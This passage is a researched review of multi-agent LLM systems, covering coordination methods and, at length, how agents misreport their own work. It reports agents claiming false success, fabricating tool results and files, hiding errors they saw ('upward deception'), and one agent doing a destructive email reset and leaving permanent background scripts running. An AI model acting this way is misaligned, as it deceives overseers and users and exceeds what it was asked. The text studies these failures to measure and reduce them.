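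Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran into this in experiments described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026). Agents of equal status coordinated through a shared file, where each one claimed a task under a lock and updated its status. Some held their locks too long or never released them. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Agents also failed while holding a lock, tried to acquire locks they already held, or changed the coordination file without taking the lock.

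Much of this trouble comes from leaving the locking to the model. Anthropic's feature uses file locking to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but the company lists lagging task status as a known limitation. Agents sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it, and the user may have to check the work and correct the list by hand.

### Version checks before writing

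Agents can instead work without locks and check for changes at the moment of writing. Engineers call this optimistic concurrency control, since it assumes that most work won't collide. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system named STORM that works as follows:

1. Every file has a version number. When an agent reads a file, STORM returns the number with the content and keeps a record of it.
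2. When the agent tries to write, STORM compares the recorded version of every file the agent has read with the current one.
3. If all of them match, STORM saves the change and raises the file's version number.
4. If any differ, STORM rejects the write. It returns the current content of the target file, a summary of what has changed there and a list of the other files that are out of date. It also reserves the target file for the agent briefly, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

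Because the comparison covers every file the agent has read, it catches stale reads as well as lost updates. In the example of the renamed function, STORM would reject A's new feature because the helper file had changed.

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with a team whose agents each had a separate working copy. The test was Commit0-Lite, in which agents write the code for 16 software libraries. The scores are the average percentage of each library's tests that passed:

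| Model | Single agent | Team with separate copies | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

STORM beat separate copies with all three models, but beat a single agent only with Claude. STORM came first with every model when all the tests were pooled, which gives large libraries more weight. Part of its lead over the single agent may come from extra steps, since the single agent had 100 and each of the team's four engineers had 80. With Claude, each percentage point of the pooled score cost 6.3 dollars with STORM, 8.6 with separate copies and 3.2 with a single agent.

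A rejected write throws away the model's work since the last read, so version checks waste a lot of work when conflicts are frequent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also identifies a gap in a common form of the check, which runs only when an agent writes. In a test with support tickets, one agent wrote a ticket and later revised it. A second agent read the first version and handed the case on without writing to the shared store, so no check ran and the next agent received the outdated ticket. Locking before the read closes this gap, and the paper recommends it where wasting a model run is worse than missing a contribution. In a test with heavy contention between an editor and a reviewer, both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session.

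Cursor also switched from locks to version checks, which Lin found simpler and more robust. The agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project kept changing without making progress. Cursor finally separated the roles, so that planner agents create tasks and worker agents carry them out without coordinating with each other. Lin reports that hundreds of workers now push changes to one shared branch with few conflicts, and that Cursor dropped a special agent for resolving conflicts because the workers could resolve them.

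This is some evidence against Yang and colleagues, who argue that even highly capable models can't sort out conflicts without explicit controls. They say collisions become almost certain as teams grow and that negotiating in natural language wastes computation. Lin's account isn't conclusive, because it is a company's description of its own system and includes no count of conflicts, and Lin credits the division of roles as well as the models.

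### Separate working copies

Many coding teams give each agent its own copy of the project, usually with the worktree feature of the version-control program Git, and merge the copies at the end. The agents can't disturb one another while they work, but they also can't see one another's changes, so incompatible decisions stay hidden until the merge. Git can detect that two agents have changed the same line, but not that one agent has renamed a function that another agent's new code calls, because the two edits are in different files and merge cleanly.

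Evidence on separate copies is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a system named CAID, which scored 63.3% with separate copies, 55.5% when its agents shared one workspace without isolation, and 57.2% with a single agent. Liu and colleagues tested with Claude and found that separate copies did no better than a shared workspace where agents were instructed to keep to their own files. Carlini's agents each worked in a separate copy and met frequent merge conflicts, which he says they could resolve.

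### Limits on staleness

Some tasks can tolerate slightly outdated information. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts the method processors use to keep their private caches consistent. Only one agent at a time may change a document, and no agent may work from a copy more than a fixed number of steps out of date. When the document changes, the other agents get a short notice that their copies are no longer valid, and each fetches the new text only when it needs it.

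The main attraction of the notices is that they save tokens. Parakhin says that agent frameworks usually resend the whole document instead. With five agents, fifty steps and an 8,192-token document, that comes to about two million tokens, most of them unchanged text. In his simulations, the notices saved between 84% and 95% of the tokens, depending on how often the document changed. The simulations counted tokens and did not test whether agents do good work from slightly outdated copies. A copy one step out of date would be enough for agent A to call the renamed function by its old name.

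### What the remedies take for granted

All of these remedies need an accurate record of what each agent has read and written, because a version check can compare only the reads on record. *CoAgent* (2026) describes an earlier system, S-Bus, which reconstructs agents' reads from their network traffic and could not detect 74% of them on a set of software-repair tasks. STORM avoids this problem by letting its engineers reach the files only through its own editor. That works for a code project but not for agents that also read web pages, messages and outside databases.

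Even a complete log of reads shows only what text entered an agent's context, which may differ from what the agent is working from now. Suppose an agent reads the helper file, and the harness later compacts the agent's history into a summary with the wrong name for a function. The file hasn't changed, so the version numbers match and STORM would accept code that calls a function that never existed.

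Task lists depend even more directly on what agents report about their own work. When an agent in Anthropic's agent teams fails to mark a finished task as completed, the team stalls, and someone may notice. If an agent marks an unfinished task as completed, the software unblocks the tasks that depend on it, and other agents start building on work that doesn't exist. Locks and version checks don't catch this error because no writes conflict.

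## What does it mean for an agent to misreport its own actions, and how often does it happen?

An agent that marks an unfinished task as completed has misreported its own work. Showing that the report is false requires something to compare it with, and a single action can leave up to four records. These records normally agree, but when they don't, the point where they diverge helps identify what went wrong and who could have noticed.

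### Four records of one action

Once the shop's refund agent has dealt with the 40-dollar refund, the four records are:

- The environment state: the payment service's accounts, which either contain a transfer to the customer or don't.
- The harness log: the call to the payment service, if there was one, and its result.
- The agent's context: the text that the model receives on its next call. It starts out with much the same material as the log, plus the model's own messages, but compaction may since have shortened it.
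- The report: what the agent tells the orchestrator.

The model writes the report from its context. It has to make another tool call to find out what the payment service's accounts contain, and it can read the log only if the harness provides a way. The orchestrator often receives only the report.

The other records have weaknesses too. Another agent may have changed the environment after the action, as when a lost update removes an edit that an agent truthfully reported. A tool can also return a false success. In some of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as a dummy key for a map service, and the tool returned success. The log, the context and the agent's report then all contain the same error.

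Logs can also have gaps, and Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) warn in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* that these can make a truthful agent look as if it had invented something. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had its own container with private files and tools, and the researchers compared the agent's claims with the container's records.

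Sometimes a message that seems to come from an agent was written by the script running it. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Earlier annotators had blamed the orchestrator for 4 of these 25 failures and other agents for 21.

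### Kinds of misreport

Five kinds of misreport are worth separating, because each leaves a different trace:

| Kind | What the agent reports | What the harness log contains | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action never taken | "Refunded" | No payment call | Still with the shop |
| Result never returned | "The service confirmed the refund" | A payment call that timed out | Unknown until someone looks |
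| Check never run | "I checked, and the refund went through" | No lookup after the payment call | Perhaps with the customer |
| Action taken and forgotten | "Not refunded yet" | A successful payment call | With the customer |
| Action on the wrong target | "Refunded" | A successful call with the wrong order number | With another customer |

An orchestrator that looks up the customer's order in the payment service would catch a refund that was never made, one the agent forgot making, and one that went to somebody else. It would not detect that a check never took place if the refund was there. An orchestrator that only searches the log for a successful payment call would miss a refund that went to somebody else.

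*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of an agent reporting actions it never took. An airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, but the database has no record of either.

Agents can report a tool result they never received or a check they never made. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe agents that handled customer tickets, and some of these agents set a ticket's status to pending because a tool "did not issue records", although they had not yet called the tool. Wang and colleagues describe a run about gyms in which the agent responsible for verification noted that the distances it had were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

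An agent can also forget an action it took, which is the reverse of reporting a false success. If it reports that the customer is still waiting for money it has already sent, the orchestrator may well order a second payment. An agent can make the same error even with a record of the action, if it doesn't recognise the action as its own. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an agent named Flux read its own earlier messages in a chat channel and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare it with the supposed copy's. Another agent in the channel diagnosed the confusion correctly but did not step in, and Flux took about six minutes to sort it out.

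The run in which an agent renamed its account to "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for a reply shows how an action on the wrong target affects the four records. The chat system contained a renamed account and a question sent to the wrong colleague. The 201-event log recorded both steps. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had also seen evidence of the mistake in two of the results it received. The rename and the question were the only two of the agent's 98 actions that changed anything outside it.

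The reports were literally accurate, because the agent was waiting and no reply had come, but they falsely implied that Alex Turner had received a question. The agent had sent a message, so checking for one would not have revealed the error. Finding it required comparing the recipient in the log with the person named in the task.

### Misreports in a live deployment

The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study ran for two weeks on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, persistent memory, a command line and a shared chat server. Twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. In three of the resulting cases, an agent gave a false or misleading account of its own work.

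In one case, a researcher named Natalie emailed a fictional password to an agent named Ash, which belonged to her colleague Chris. She asked Ash to keep it secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup. Natalie approved twice, and Ash did the reset and claimed that the secret had been deleted. Chris opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had wiped only the email software on its own machine, while the message was stored on the provider's servers. The reset also cut Ash off from its email until Chris reinstalled the software. The next day Ash published an account of the episode, including the line "Nuclear options work", on a social network for agents.

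Another researcher asked Ash to put a timestamp in a file and watch the file for changes. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" The scripts existed, so the announcement was true, but nothing in it indicated that Ash had turned a short request into a permanent change on its owner's server. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the problems correctly but left both scripts running.

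The third case began with a real mistake, when Ash named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them, Alex, demanded that Ash delete everything it had stored about them. Ash removed the names from its memory files and assured him that "the record is gone". But the conversation containing the names was still in its context, and it privately acknowledged to another researcher that it knew Alex. When challenged, Ash accurately explained the difference between its files and its current session, but by then this looked evasive. Shapira and colleagues comment that each of its statements was defensible on its own, but that together they looked dishonest.

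These are single cases, and the researchers did not try to estimate how often misreports happen. They deliberately put the agents under pressure, the agent software was at an early stage and often broke, and all three cases involve agents running Kimi K2.5, though two other agents in the study ran Claude Opus 4.6. The cases still show that misreports occur in ordinary conversation with real email and files, outside any benchmark. Shapira and colleagues say misreports matter more than a chatbot's errors because they leave a false record of the system's state, and people and other agents may base later decisions on it.

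### Mistake or lie

Comparing an agent's report with its context helps show whether the agent is mistaken or lying. Suppose a summary in the refund agent's context wrongly states that the refund went through. If the agent then reports "refunded", it is repeating an earlier mistake. If the context instead contains the payment service's error message and the agent still reports "refunded", the report contradicts the agent's own evidence. That looks more like a lie, but it could also be an oversight, since a model can miss or misread part of a long context.

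Words such as "believe" are shorthand here. Shapira and colleagues use them only for observable behaviour and what agents write about themselves, and make no claim about inner experience. So one can ask whether an agent's report matches its context without settling what, if anything, the model believes.

Some false reports follow from the agent's instructions. In one group of scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave an agent a private memo telling it to conceal the cause of a security incident and give a different story, while another agent held the only evidence of the real cause. In their legal scenarios, agents made false statements without any such instruction. One agent preparing an antitrust case listed an expert report as "not provided", although another agent in its directory had the report and the first agent had never contacted it.

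Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outside observer cannot distinguish such a false "not provided" from deliberate deception without auditing the environment logs. Even the logs may show only that the statement is false. Whether the agent's own evidence contradicted it depends on what was in the agent's context when it wrote the message, which the receiver also lacks. A mistaken agent and a lying agent can send the same sentence and repeat it if the receiver asks them to confirm.

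An honest but mistaken agent can equivocate, telling different people different stories, just as a liar can. Ash told Alex publicly that the record was gone and told another researcher privately that it knew him, and there is no sign that Ash planned this.

Why the agent misreported its action matters to the engineers, because a faulty summary and a model that disregards its own evidence need different fixes, though the cause makes no difference to the customer waiting for her refund.

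### What the MAST taxonomy captures

One widely used classification of failures in agent teams has no category for misreports. It is called MAST and comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It distinguishes 14 failure modes, and the accompanying dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 runs of seven agent frameworks with a yes or no for each mode. Five of the modes touch on misreports:

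- Reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent does something other than what its reasoning says. An agent that announces a refund and never makes the call would fall under this.
- Loss of conversation history, which can leave an agent unaware of what it has already done.
- Premature termination, in which the work stops too early. The agent may or may not claim that it is finished.
- No or incomplete verification, which includes checks that an agent claims to have run.
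- Incorrect verification, in which a check takes place and passes something that is wrong.

None of these requires a false statement, since an agent can stop early or skip a check and still report that accurately. Counts of MAST modes therefore don't measure how often agents misreport their actions.

Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to 95 failed runs, most of them from question-answering tasks. A run could have several modes, and the average was 2.9. Reasoning-action mismatch appeared in 43 runs, missing or incomplete verification in 44, incorrect verification in 44 and premature termination in 22. The team also recorded how each failure began, and found that runs with the same mode had very different origins. Of the 44 runs with incorrect verification, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a garbled handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective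 task description.

Their category of fabrication comes closer to misreporting. It covers agents that assert a fact they never observed, a lookup result they never received or a verification they never performed, as well as the placeholder arguments mentioned above. Of the 95 failures, 25 (26%) began with a fabrication. The share was 39% in teams where a manager assembles a group of named experts, and 7% in Magentic-One. These figures include invented facts about the world as well as false accounts of the agent's own work, and they leave out misreports that came later in a run. A language model did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for how often human readers would agree with it.

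### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani measured false success more directly, using two existing collections of runs. The larger contains 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the state the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

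Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. One set of text patterns matches claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and another matches admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if only the first set matches, an honest failure if only the second does, and ambiguous if both or neither match.

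| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

(Advani also gives the retail figure as 48%.) The share of failures in which a model claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. It was roughly 30 to 35% for the two Claude models and 40 to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5.

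Telecom has a lower share of false successes than the airline and retail domains. Only the agent can change the database in the airline and retail tasks, while the telecom tasks include troubleshooting the customer's device, and the simulated customer can check the state independently. That may well discourage false claims, or correct them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because there is only one such domain and it produced just 15 false successes. The text patterns may also explain part of the difference, since several of them look for refunds, reservations and orders and could easily miss a claim like "your data should be working now". But even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline figure.

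The labels are cruder than the percentages suggest. The patterns match any sentence containing "has been", so "your request has been denied" would count as a claim of success. This seems to have caused few errors. In a manual check of 200 failures, readers confirmed 92 of the 100 that the patterns had labelled as false successes.

The second problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that the database comparison covers the whole task, and the labelling never checks the particular claim in the closing message. Suppose a customer wants a refund and a new delivery address, and the agent changes only the address and writes "your address has been updated". The run would count as a false success even though the sentence is true. The message isn't strictly a misreport, but it still misleads a customer who takes it to mean that everything is finished. Advani's figures therefore probably overstate how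 often agents say something false, and come closer to measuring how often a failed task ends with a message that sounds like success.

The second collection avoids the text patterns. AppWorld is a benchmark in which coding agents perform tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check whether it did the task. Of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The status refers to the whole task, so the comparison is fair. Many of these agents had only read data before they declared success.

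The 75.8% figure comes from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far behind current models. It also covers only two of the four agent designs in the collection, because Advani excluded two that never wrote "fail". Excluding them is sensible for measuring how agents assess themselves, but they are the worst case for anyone who has to act on the reports. Those two designs wrote "success" 2,602 times, and that status showed only that the agent had stopped.

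### What a completion report is worth

All of these percentages are shares of failures. An orchestrator that receives a completion report doesn't know whether the task failed, and needs to know how many completion reports are false. This depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how often it hides a failure. If *s* is the share of tasks it completes and *f* the share of failures it reports as completed, the share of false completion reports is

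(1 − *s*) × *f* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*),

provided that the agent also reports every success. In retail, 47% of 895 failures is about 421 false claims. Set against 3,134 real successes, they make up 421 / 3,555, or roughly 12% of all completion reports. The same calculation with Advani's other counts gives:

| Setting | Tasks completed | Failures reported as completed | Completion reports that are false |
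|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 24% | 76% | 71% |

The AppWorld row includes only runs that ended with a status. Of 2,014 "success" statuses, 1,425 were false. The contrast with retail comes mostly from the AppWorld agents' low success rate. If they had completed 78% of their tasks and reported success just as often when they failed, about 18% of their completion reports would have been false.

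The 12% for retail is a rough figure. If one successful run in ten ended without an explicit claim, it would rise to 13%. If all the ambiguous failures were also false claims, it would then rise to a little over 18%. Failures where the closing message was true of part of the task would lower it, but Advani's data are not enough to determine by how much. The runs also involve one agent talking to a customer, and neither benchmark tests whether agents report more or less accurately to an orchestrator.

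Even so, 12% is high for a message that other agents treat as fact. An orchestrator that collects five such reports has a 47% chance that at least one is false, if the errors are independent. Reports are also less reliable on harder tasks, where the orchestrator has the most reason to want them, so it can't assume that an agent's record on easy work will carry over. If an agent conceals 47% of its failures, about 2% of its completion reports are false when it succeeds at 95% of its tasks, and 32% are false when it succeeds at half of them.

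Newer models still misreport their actions, although there is no comparable rate for them. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied used models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and still reported that documents were missing when they had never requested them. One agent claimed to have no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched the pages with a shell script. This claim is also a misreport, and a receiver that accepts it gives up on a task that was possible.

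## Why do agents get their own past wrong?

An agent reconstructs its past from the text in its context, which can be wrong or incomplete. A failed tool call may have returned what looked like success, a summary may have replaced the original history, or another agent may have passed on a conclusion without the observations behind it. An agent restored from a checkpoint also has no record of what it did after that checkpoint. In other cases, the context contains a clear error message and the agent reports success anyway.

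In *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026) show how closely an agent's sense of its progress depends on its running summary. Their agents worked from such a summary while answering questions about very long documents. At each step, the researchers gave the model only the summary, asked how far the task had got and what information was missing, and measured the model's uncertainty about each word of its reply. Uncertainty fell as the agent collected evidence in successful runs, but generally stayed level or rose in failed runs. The measure can't detect a confident misreport, because an agent with a clear but false summary would also score as certain.

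### Tools that hide their own failures

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the tool always fails. Each question asks for an exact value, such as the balance of an invented bank account, that only one tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool and returns the same unusable response however often the model retries. In two of the eight failure types, the response has the status "error". In the other six, the status is "ok" but the value is missing, garbled or otherwise useless.

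The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger model from the same family labelled its answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it asserted a value that the response could not support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as a policy that did not exist. False reasons were rare (at most 1.7% of answers), so almost all the dishonest answers were unsupported values.

With a neutral prompt, 10.2% of answers were dishonest. A prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value from the tool raised this to 14.1%. The highest rate, 24.7%, came from the prompt that ships with CrewAI, a framework for building agents, though that test used a simpler single-turn setup. Under the 14.1% prompt, the kind of failure made an enormous difference:

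| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| Nothing | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals its failure. That holds for the last two rows, but the hidden failures vary widely. On average about 19% of them led to a dishonest answer, so the model noticed the problem unaided about four times in five. It did worst when something else appeared where the answer should have been. Some of those answers only repeated the unusable text, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", which counted as fabrication just as an invented balance did.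 A person would probably notice the unusable text, but software that copies the value into another system might not.

The 10 to 25% range applies only to questions where the tool had failed, and three quarters of those failures were hidden. The range is not an estimate of how often agents invent results in ordinary use. In the refund example, a hidden failure would be a payment service returning "ok" with an empty transaction number. The refund agent might well report "refunded", and the harness log would show a successful call if the orchestrator checked it.

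Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts of nine production frameworks and found that none specifies what a model should do when a tool fails. They then added an instruction to their own prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The instruction listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and redacted placeholders. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, with 92 items improving and one getting worse. When the prompt told the model to check the response but didn't give it a status to report, the rate was 6.5%.

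The researchers call this addition a single sentence, though it runs to several lines, and it produced an order-of-magnitude gain only in their own prompt. In the frameworks' prompts, it cut the fabrication rate from 28.3% to 6.1% (CrewAI, on a subset of the domains), from 13.4% to 3.6% (LlamaIndex) and from 12.1% to 5.8% (smolagents). Every response in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score, and the results don't show how often the addition would make a model reject good data. The three other models in the study were also small or older, and they fabricated more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

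### Summaries that replace the history

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studied compaction in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. OpenClaw prompts a model to write a summary with sections for decisions, open to-dos, constraints, pending user requests and exact identifiers. The agent then keeps only this summary, the original task, and the most recent action and result. The next compaction starts from this summary.

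Min and Chen collected 29 summarisation prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them ask for decisions or next steps. The resulting summaries therefore mix results that tools returned with plans and interpretations that the summarising model wrote. The agent sees both in the same form and cannot tell them apart.

To measure the mixture, they ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent and the summariser. A separate model judged whether each of 26,881 summary entries contained information from a tool result or the previous summary. It found no such source for 3.4% of the exact identifiers, 21.0% of the decisions, 67.7% of the open to-dos and 86.1% of the pending user requests.

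These figures sound worse than they are. A to-do is part of the agent's plan, which no tool result contains. The judge also did not accept the user's instructions as a source, and OpenClaw automatically copies the user's request to the top of the pending requests. These copies probably make up nearly half of that section, which has 1,384 entries across 667 summaries. The judge was also strict, so Min and Chen treat their percentages as upper limits. Most importantly, entries without a source were correct 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for entries with one.

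Even a small share of wrong summary entries can matter if the agent acts on them. Of the 270 runs, 44 failed, and Min and Chen set aside nine of these because the benchmark's reference solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, three contradicted a tool result and four had support. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend movie titles that matched her request. The summary reduced this to a to-do about texting her the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

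That example is typical, because most of the 29 harmful entries were about the task rather than the agent's past. Fifteen changed the meaning of a constraint, and five added a deliverable nobody had asked for. Three contradicted a tool result, and the remaining six either carried forward an earlier choice or presented a partial result as complete. So between three and nine entries misrecorded what had happened.

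It is also unclear how many of the 35 failures the summaries caused. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, the same agent failed 15.9% of runs with its full history and 23.2% with summaries, which suggests that about two thirds of the failures would have occurred without summaries. Language models traced the failures to their causes, and two rounds agreed on which actions followed an entry, but an agent can follow an entry without failing because of it. In one task, all three runs had the same misleading entry, and one still succeeded.

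Min and Chen's remedy is to delete every entry for which the judge finds no source, at each compaction, and to leave the rest unchanged. This removed 13% to 21% of entries. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs:

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Summaries | Pruned summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
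| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Pruning helped in all four settings, although the mean success rate fell by one point in the last. Since the deleted entries were nearly as accurate as the others, the gain probably comes from making the agent reread the original task, which stays in its context. In one case, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, except that they had not meditated today. The summary recorded this as a decision to leave out meditation, and two of three runs failed. Without that entry, the agent went back to the instruction, set meditation to "no" and succeeded in every run.

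Pruning may not work in a long conversation where the user's earlier messages have themselves been summarized. Min and Chen did not test this case. Pruning also checks where an entry came from, not whether it is true. If a payment service wrongly answered "ok" to a refund request, the entry "customer refunded" would have a source and stay in the summary.

### Forgetting what is already done

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents still know where they are in a task after compaction. They took AppWorld runs that were about to end, gave the model different versions of the history and sampled ten next actions from each. The agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, but in only 44.6% with a summary limited to about 2,000 tokens. Discarding the oldest turns to fit the same limit gave 77.2%, even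 though the agent then had less information about the early part of the task. Min and colleagues suggest that agents use the exact sequence of recent actions and results to tell what they have finished, and that a summary blurs that sequence.

They then examined 590 points where compaction had occurred. At each point, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the raw recent history or the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action hit an error about 11 percentage points more often. The agent also repeated actions more often, by three points on the first action and by more from the second onwards.

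Most of the repetition in AppWorld does little damage because the agent can look up the same information again, but repeating a payment can do more damage.

The study is preliminary and uses one benchmark. Min and colleagues can't say whether the summaries left out the relevant facts, distorted them or kept them in a form the model used badly. But the wording of the summariser's instructions mattered a good deal. An automatically revised prompt raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% with the full history. The same prompt raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with the full history. At least for Kimi-K2.7-Code, the damage came largely from how the summaries were written, not from compaction itself.

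### Conclusions without their evidence

A handoff between agents has much the same effect as a compaction, except that the receiver never had the original history. An orchestrator that reads "refunded" can't tell whether the refund agent saw a transaction number, saw an empty reply or assumed the call had worked.

In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps an agent to have access to the evidence behind its conclusions. Their system gives a coding agent a short statement of its current facts, hypotheses and work items at each step, and keeps every action and result in a separate archive. Entries in the statement link to the records behind them. If a test fails, or the agent reopens work it had marked as completed, ordinary software puts the linked records back into the context. For example, an agent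 might inspect a configuration file at step 6, conclude that one setting causes a bug and change it. If a check fails at step 24, the agent gets the file's original contents again along with its old conclusion.

The version that could recover evidence for completed work solved 86.9% of 150 software-repair tasks with a DeepSeek model, compared with 80.0% for a version that recovered evidence only for current work. Token use and running time barely changed. The versions were otherwise the same, so the gain of about seven points seems to come from that extra evidence.

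But this was one agent handing its context to itself, so any gain for a team is a guess. A team would also need an archive that both sender and receiver can read, which is harder to arrange across organisations. And an agent starts recovery only when something visibly goes wrong or it has doubts. If the refund agent writes "refunded" and no later step fails, no agent has a reason to check the archive.

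### Concealing an error the agent has seen

Better records would not help an agent that already has the correct information but reports something else. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "upward deception", after a term from management research for employees hiding bad news from their superiors. They define it as a final report that implies more success than the run achieved, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

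They gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed. The tasks came from fields such as medicine, economics and law, and the users never encouraged the agents to lie. GPT-5 judged the answers:

| Situation | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading a file were broken | Answered without mentioning the failure or another source | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
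| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without mentioning the gap or another source | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent had no download tool | Did not report that the download had failed | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report that the download had failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

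In the broken-tool tasks, the tools returned explicit error messages, and the agents often noticed them. One log contained the line "Dose found: None", but the agent then reported a specific dose of a medicine with a plausible explanation. When a download was impossible, some agents wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as though it were the real one. This happened in 22.3% of the tasks without a download tool and 45.0% of those with a nonexistent file. A check that the file exists would pass, because the agent has changed the environment to match its report.

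These results conflict with Sethi and colleagues' finding that agents report a failure honestly when the tool signals it. The smolagents framework doesn't explain the difference, since Guo and colleagues used its standard prompt, and Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers to signalled failures under that prompt. The tasks are a likelier explanation. In Sethi and colleagues' test, a model couldn't know the balance of an invented account and had no other way to look it up. Guo and colleagues' agents worked through longer tasks about familiar subjects and could search the web, so they could often come up with a plausible answer. The error messages they received were also ordinary text, such as a message that a software module was missing, with no status field.

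Part of the concealment comes from instructions that give agents no way to report a failure. Many of the tasks demanded an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement for three models, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An agent that may answer only A, B, C or D can't report a broken tool without disobeying, and it is harsh to call its choice of a letter deception. Still, about half or more of the failures went unreported without the requirement. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems had a larger effect, but left between 25% and 50% of failures unreported.

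All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 always reported that the file did not exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's work on reducing deception in that model. In the broken-tool tasks, however, it failed to report the problem 62.5% of the time.

### What the model's internal states contain

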